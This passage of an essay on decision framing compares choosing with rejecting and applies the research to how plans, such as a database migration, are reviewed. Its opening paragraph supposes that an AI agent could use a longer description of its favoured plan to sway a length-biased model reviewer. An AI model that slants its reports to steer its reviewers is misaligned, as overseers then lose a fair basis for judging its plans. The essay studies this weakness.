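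A careful reviewer would realise that if one plan is easy to undo, the other may not be. But participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans as readily as correct ones, which suggests that people often don't check. Something as superficial as length can sway model reviewers. In the bird pictures, Qwen found the right answer 93.4% of the time when its description was longer than the others and 26.6% of the time when it was shorter. Telling it to reject three options instead of choosing one changed these figures by only 12 and 5 points. Larger commercial models also preferred longer options. If this preference carries over to plans, an agent's longer description of its favourite plan could help that plan more than the reviewer's instruction could hurt it.

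## How can a review be run so that the wording does not decide the outcome?

In Shafir's custody problem, most of the people asked which parent should get custody chose Parent B, and so did most of the people asked which parent should be denied it. If one question were the better guide to what people wanted, an organiser could ask only that one.

### Whether either answer reveals the preference

If people form a preference while answering, as Slovic argued, the traveller had no settled opinion of the two holidays for either question to distort. Keys and Schwartz (2007) add that consistency isn't a sufficient test of a good decision, because a question's framing can affect the later experience as well as the choice. A traveller who picked the sunny spot for its beaches may spend the week noticing the beaches, while one who kept the average spot to avoid cold water may spend it feeling relieved.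 If both are content, it makes little sense to call either answer a mistake.

This argument is less persuasive for the database migration. Whether customers keep their records doesn't depend on which question the reviewer answered. Keys and Schwartz accept formal principles as a guide where those principles capture most of what matters and the framing hardly affects experience. A technical plan nearly fits that description. Many people also have preferences that don't depend on the question. When Shafir gave people both versions of a lottery problem, only 22% contradicted themselves.

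### Whether one question distorts less

Shafir suggested that rejecting may be the less biased task. Rejecters rephrased the question as its opposite far more often than choosers did, so more of them may have considered both sides. The noisy-rejection account implies instead that rejecting is simply less accurate than choosing. But Ganzach assumes, for simplicity, that people make no errors when choosing, so his calculation can't show that choosing is accurate. Testing that requires a measure of what people want that doesn't depend on either question.

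Su and Shenhav built such a measure in *Fewer Voters Opt Out of Decisions to Reject the Worst Candidate*. Their 91 participants gave their positions on 13 political issues and rated how important each issue was to them. The researchers then invented candidates with positions on two issues each, and used each participant's answers to predict which of two candidates they would like more. Each participant saw 100 such pairs. Some voted for the better candidate and others voted against the worse one, and everyone could skip a ballot.

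Choosers voted for the candidate closer to their views 79.0% of the time, and rejecters voted against the more distant candidate 72.7% of the time. If choosers never answered backwards, about 11% of rejecters' answers would have to be backwards to produce this gap, which is less than half the rate that fits the 2021 replication. The comparison may also make choosers look more accurate than they were, because they skipped most of the ballots on which both candidates were unappealing, while rejecters voted on most of them. Su and Shenhav found that people decided fastest when choosing between two good candidates or rejecting one of two bad ones, so neither question was easier for every pair.

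In *Mean and Variability Effects in Decision Framing*, Greenacre (2016) showed 102 Mechanical Turk workers all 28 possible pairs of eight flights or eight car rentals. Each worker saw the pairs twice, once to choose and once to reject. When people rejected, the most popular flight won about nine percentage points fewer of its pairings and the least popular won about nine points more, as we would expect if rejecting is noisier than choosing. Answers also varied more from person to person when rejecting, but mainly for the best and worst products. Noise could explain that too, because when nearly everyone agrees about a product, mistakes cause most of the differences in their answers.

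Greenacre also found that the gap disappeared, but only when people were already familiar with rejecting the same kind of product. Reviewers who veto database plans every week may therefore make few mistakes with them, but may not be as reliable with hiring plans. He tested flights and cars, not enriched and plain options, so we can't tell from his results whether practice would also remove the compatibility effect.

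### How much the drawbacks should count

The right answer arguably also depends on the stakes. A company can migrate again if it regrets the routine migration, but it may never recover lost records. It is reasonable to weigh the possible loss of records heavily, and if a veto question makes reviewers do so, the veto answer may be the wiser one.

But this justifies a heavy weight on only one drawback, whereas under compatibility a veto question raises the weight of every drawback, including the short planned outage. It may also count the same harm twice. If a reviewer gives the bold plan −6 because it is hard to undo, that score already reflects how bad the harm would be, so doubling it for seriousness would overstate the harm. Noisy rejection can even help an unpopular risky plan. A company that wants caution about irreversible harm should therefore state that in its rules instead of relying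 on the word "veto".

### Asking both ways

An organiser who doesn't trust either question can ask both and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the options are close. For the two migration plans, the review could go as follows.

1. The reviewer reads both plans and names the one to carry out. She names the bold plan.
2. She works on other things for a while. Greenacre put unrelated questions between his two tasks and had half of the participants start with each task, and a company could do the same across its reviews.
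3. She sees the same descriptions in the opposite order and strikes out one plan. The screen shows which plan remains and asks her to confirm it. She strikes out the bold plan and confirms that she means to keep the routine one.
4. The system runs neither plan, because her answers conflict, and shows her both.
5. She identifies what divides the two answers, which is that the bold plan is hard to undo, and asks the engineers whether they can change that.

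The table shows how the engineers' answer would affect her scores. As before, drawbacks get half weight when she approves and double weight when she vetoes.

| What the engineers find | Bold plan | Routine plan | Approve-one winner | Veto-the-rest winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | +8, −6 | +3, −1 | Bold (5 to 2.5) | Routine (1 to −4) |
| Keeping a copy of the old database makes undoing easy | +8, −2 | +3, −1 | Bold (7 to 2.5) | Bold (4 to 1) |
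| Undoing would be impossible | +8, −12 | +3, −1 | Routine (2.5 to 2) | Routine (1 to −16) |

In the last two rows, the new information settles the decision under both questions. If the engineers find nothing new, the company needs a tie-breaking rule, such as running the plan that is easier to undo. It should set the rule before the review, or someone could pick the rule that favours their own plan.

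If the compatibility account is right, asking both ways works well, because only people who are nearly undecided give conflicting answers. If the noisy-rejection account is right, most conflicts are slips. Suppose reviewers err 2% of the time when approving (roughly the rate at which Chen's choosers failed the practice question) and 24% of the time when vetoing. A quarter of reviews would then end in conflict. When the two answers agreed, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time, compared with 2% for approval alone. This small improvement would require a second reading of every plan and a follow-up on a quarter of them. The confirmation in step 3 would help by catching slips before they count as conflicts.

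A reviewer can give matching answers to both questions and still be wrong. If the summary leaves out the bold plan's drawback, she will favor that plan both times. With a model reviewer, asking the second question takes little extra effort, but the company has to repeat both questions to tell a real conflict between the answers from chance.

### Scoring the plans before picking one

Reviewers could instead score every plan on the same criteria, using weights the company set beforehand, and rank the plans by their totals. Nobody is then asked which plan to choose or which to reject. The scores below run from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

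| Criterion | Bold plan | Routine plan |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved | 8 | 3 |
| Avoiding downtime | 9 | 6 |
| Ease of undoing | 1 | 9 |
| Total with equal weights | 18 | 18 |
| Total if ease of undoing counts double | 19 | 27 |

Both plans get a score for ease of undoing, so the person who writes the summary can no longer turn one plan's drawback into the other's advantage. Reviewers who disagree about the stakes now argue about a weight that everyone can see. In this example, the weight decides the outcome, so the review still depends on judgment, but reviewers make that judgment before anyone has a favourite.

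No experiment described here tested scoring as a remedy. The closest evidence comes from surveys that Shafir and Cheek ran before writing new custody problems, in which people rated each parent's features. When participants in one survey rated "average working hours" twice, the average barely changed, from 2.03 to 1.98 on a scale from −5 to 5, but individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.77 the second time. People rated "lots of work-related travel" as neutral in late 2017 but as negative by autumn 2022, so a company that reuses old scores or weights could be applying opinions its reviewers no longer hold.

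In Su and Shenhav's experiment, scores based on people's own stated views predicted choosers' votes about four times out of five. Some of the misses were probably careless votes, and others may reflect considerations that the scores left out. A reviewer who disagrees with the total may have been careless or may have considered something the scores omit, so the company should ask her why before overruling her or the scores.

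Scoring helps under both accounts because it avoids both the question that shifts the weight on drawbacks and the question that people misread. But according to *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), people are much better at comparing options than at expressing how desirable one is in isolation. Reviewers can partly get around this by scoring all the plans on one criterion before moving to the next. Filling in a score sheet may also distort preferences in its own way, as Tversky and colleagues argued that matching does. Scoring also takes longer as plans and criteria are added, since two plans and three criteria need six scores, but ten plans and six criteria need 60.

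### Striking out plans that fail a minimum

A method that takes less work is to set a minimum requirement, remove the plans that fail it, and choose among the rest. The company might require that engineers be able to restore the customer records within a day. A reviewer first checks each plan against that rule, then compares the ones that pass.

This order has some support, because Su and Shenhav found that rejecting is easier when the options are bad and choosing is easier when they are good. In *A paper on "rejection-based" decisions*, Bhardwaj (2025) announced a model of people who reject first, which he and Kriti Manocha developed for situations in which people know what they don't want but not what they do want. The model formally defines the worst options and derives the choices that follow. It is a theory of how people choose, however, and doesn't show that rejecting first leads to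 better choices.

Checking against a rule also reduces the effect of mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly failing any plan. The best of ten plans is checked only once, so it survives 95% of the time, compared with 63% in the earlier example of striking out plans one at a time. If the compatibility explanation is right, she gives extra weight only to the drawbacks the company listed. The final question, which asks her to choose, may still make her underrate smaller drawbacks, but she can no longer pick a plan that fails the minimum.

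The drawback of a minimum is that it ignores a plan's advantages. If the bold plan would need 26 hours to restore the records, it is rejected no matter how much money it saves. Minimums suit harms that no saving could make up for. For anything else, a score is better, because a plan that falls slightly short on one criterion can make up for it on another.

The company also has to decide what happens if no plan is good enough. In Su and Shenhav's experiment, choosers skipped 82.8% of the ballots with the least appealing pairs, while rejecters skipped 27.6%. In a second experiment, which listed "No Vote" beside the two candidates, the figures were 86.0% and 25.2%. Su and Shenhav see the lower rate as a benefit, since an election produces a winner anyway and people who abstain have no say in it. For plans, it could be harmful, because running nothing may be the best decision. A reviewer told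 to veto the worse of two bad plans might let the other go ahead, even if they would otherwise have turned down both. Any veto question should therefore include the option of vetoing everything.

### Giving reviewers different questions

If several people review the same plans, the organiser can ask some to approve and others to veto, then count how many reviewers end up with each plan, either by approving it or by leaving it unvetoed. Most of the experiments split people this way, but to measure the effect of the question rather than cancel it.

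The earlier panel of nine is drawn from a pool in which 70% of reviewers would approve the bold plan. Under noisy rejection, 60% would keep it when asked for a veto. If compatibility also counts against the plan, the 60% might fall to about 45%. The table gives the chance that the bold plan wins a majority.

| Assumption | All nine approve | All nine veto | Five approve, four veto |
|---|---|---|---|
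| Noisy rejection alone | 90% | 73% | 84% |
| Noisy rejection and compatibility | 90% | 38% | 72% |

The mixed panel gives a result between those of the other two, so the organiser's choice of question matters less. But if rejecting is just a noisier version of approving, the mixed panel is a poorer guide to what reviewers want than a panel that only approves. Mixing makes sense mainly when the organiser suspects a compatibility effect and doesn't know how much weight drawbacks should get. It takes no extra time per reviewer, but it needs a panel, and nine people are too few to tell whether the two halves disagree because of the question or because of their tastes.

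Abstentions can also distort a panel's result. Su and Shenhav simulated an election between two groups of voters, each preferring its own candidate by the same margin. One group liked both candidates fairly well, while the other disliked both. When voters had to pick the better candidate, the second group abstained so often that its candidate could lose even when that group was the majority. When they voted against the worse candidate, the outcome followed the majority much more closely. On a review panel, the people who dislike every plan may have noticed the most problems. If they leave the form blank, the organiser can't tell whether they object to both plans or don't mind which one runs. Separate boxes for "approve", "object" and "no opinion" on each plan would record the difference.
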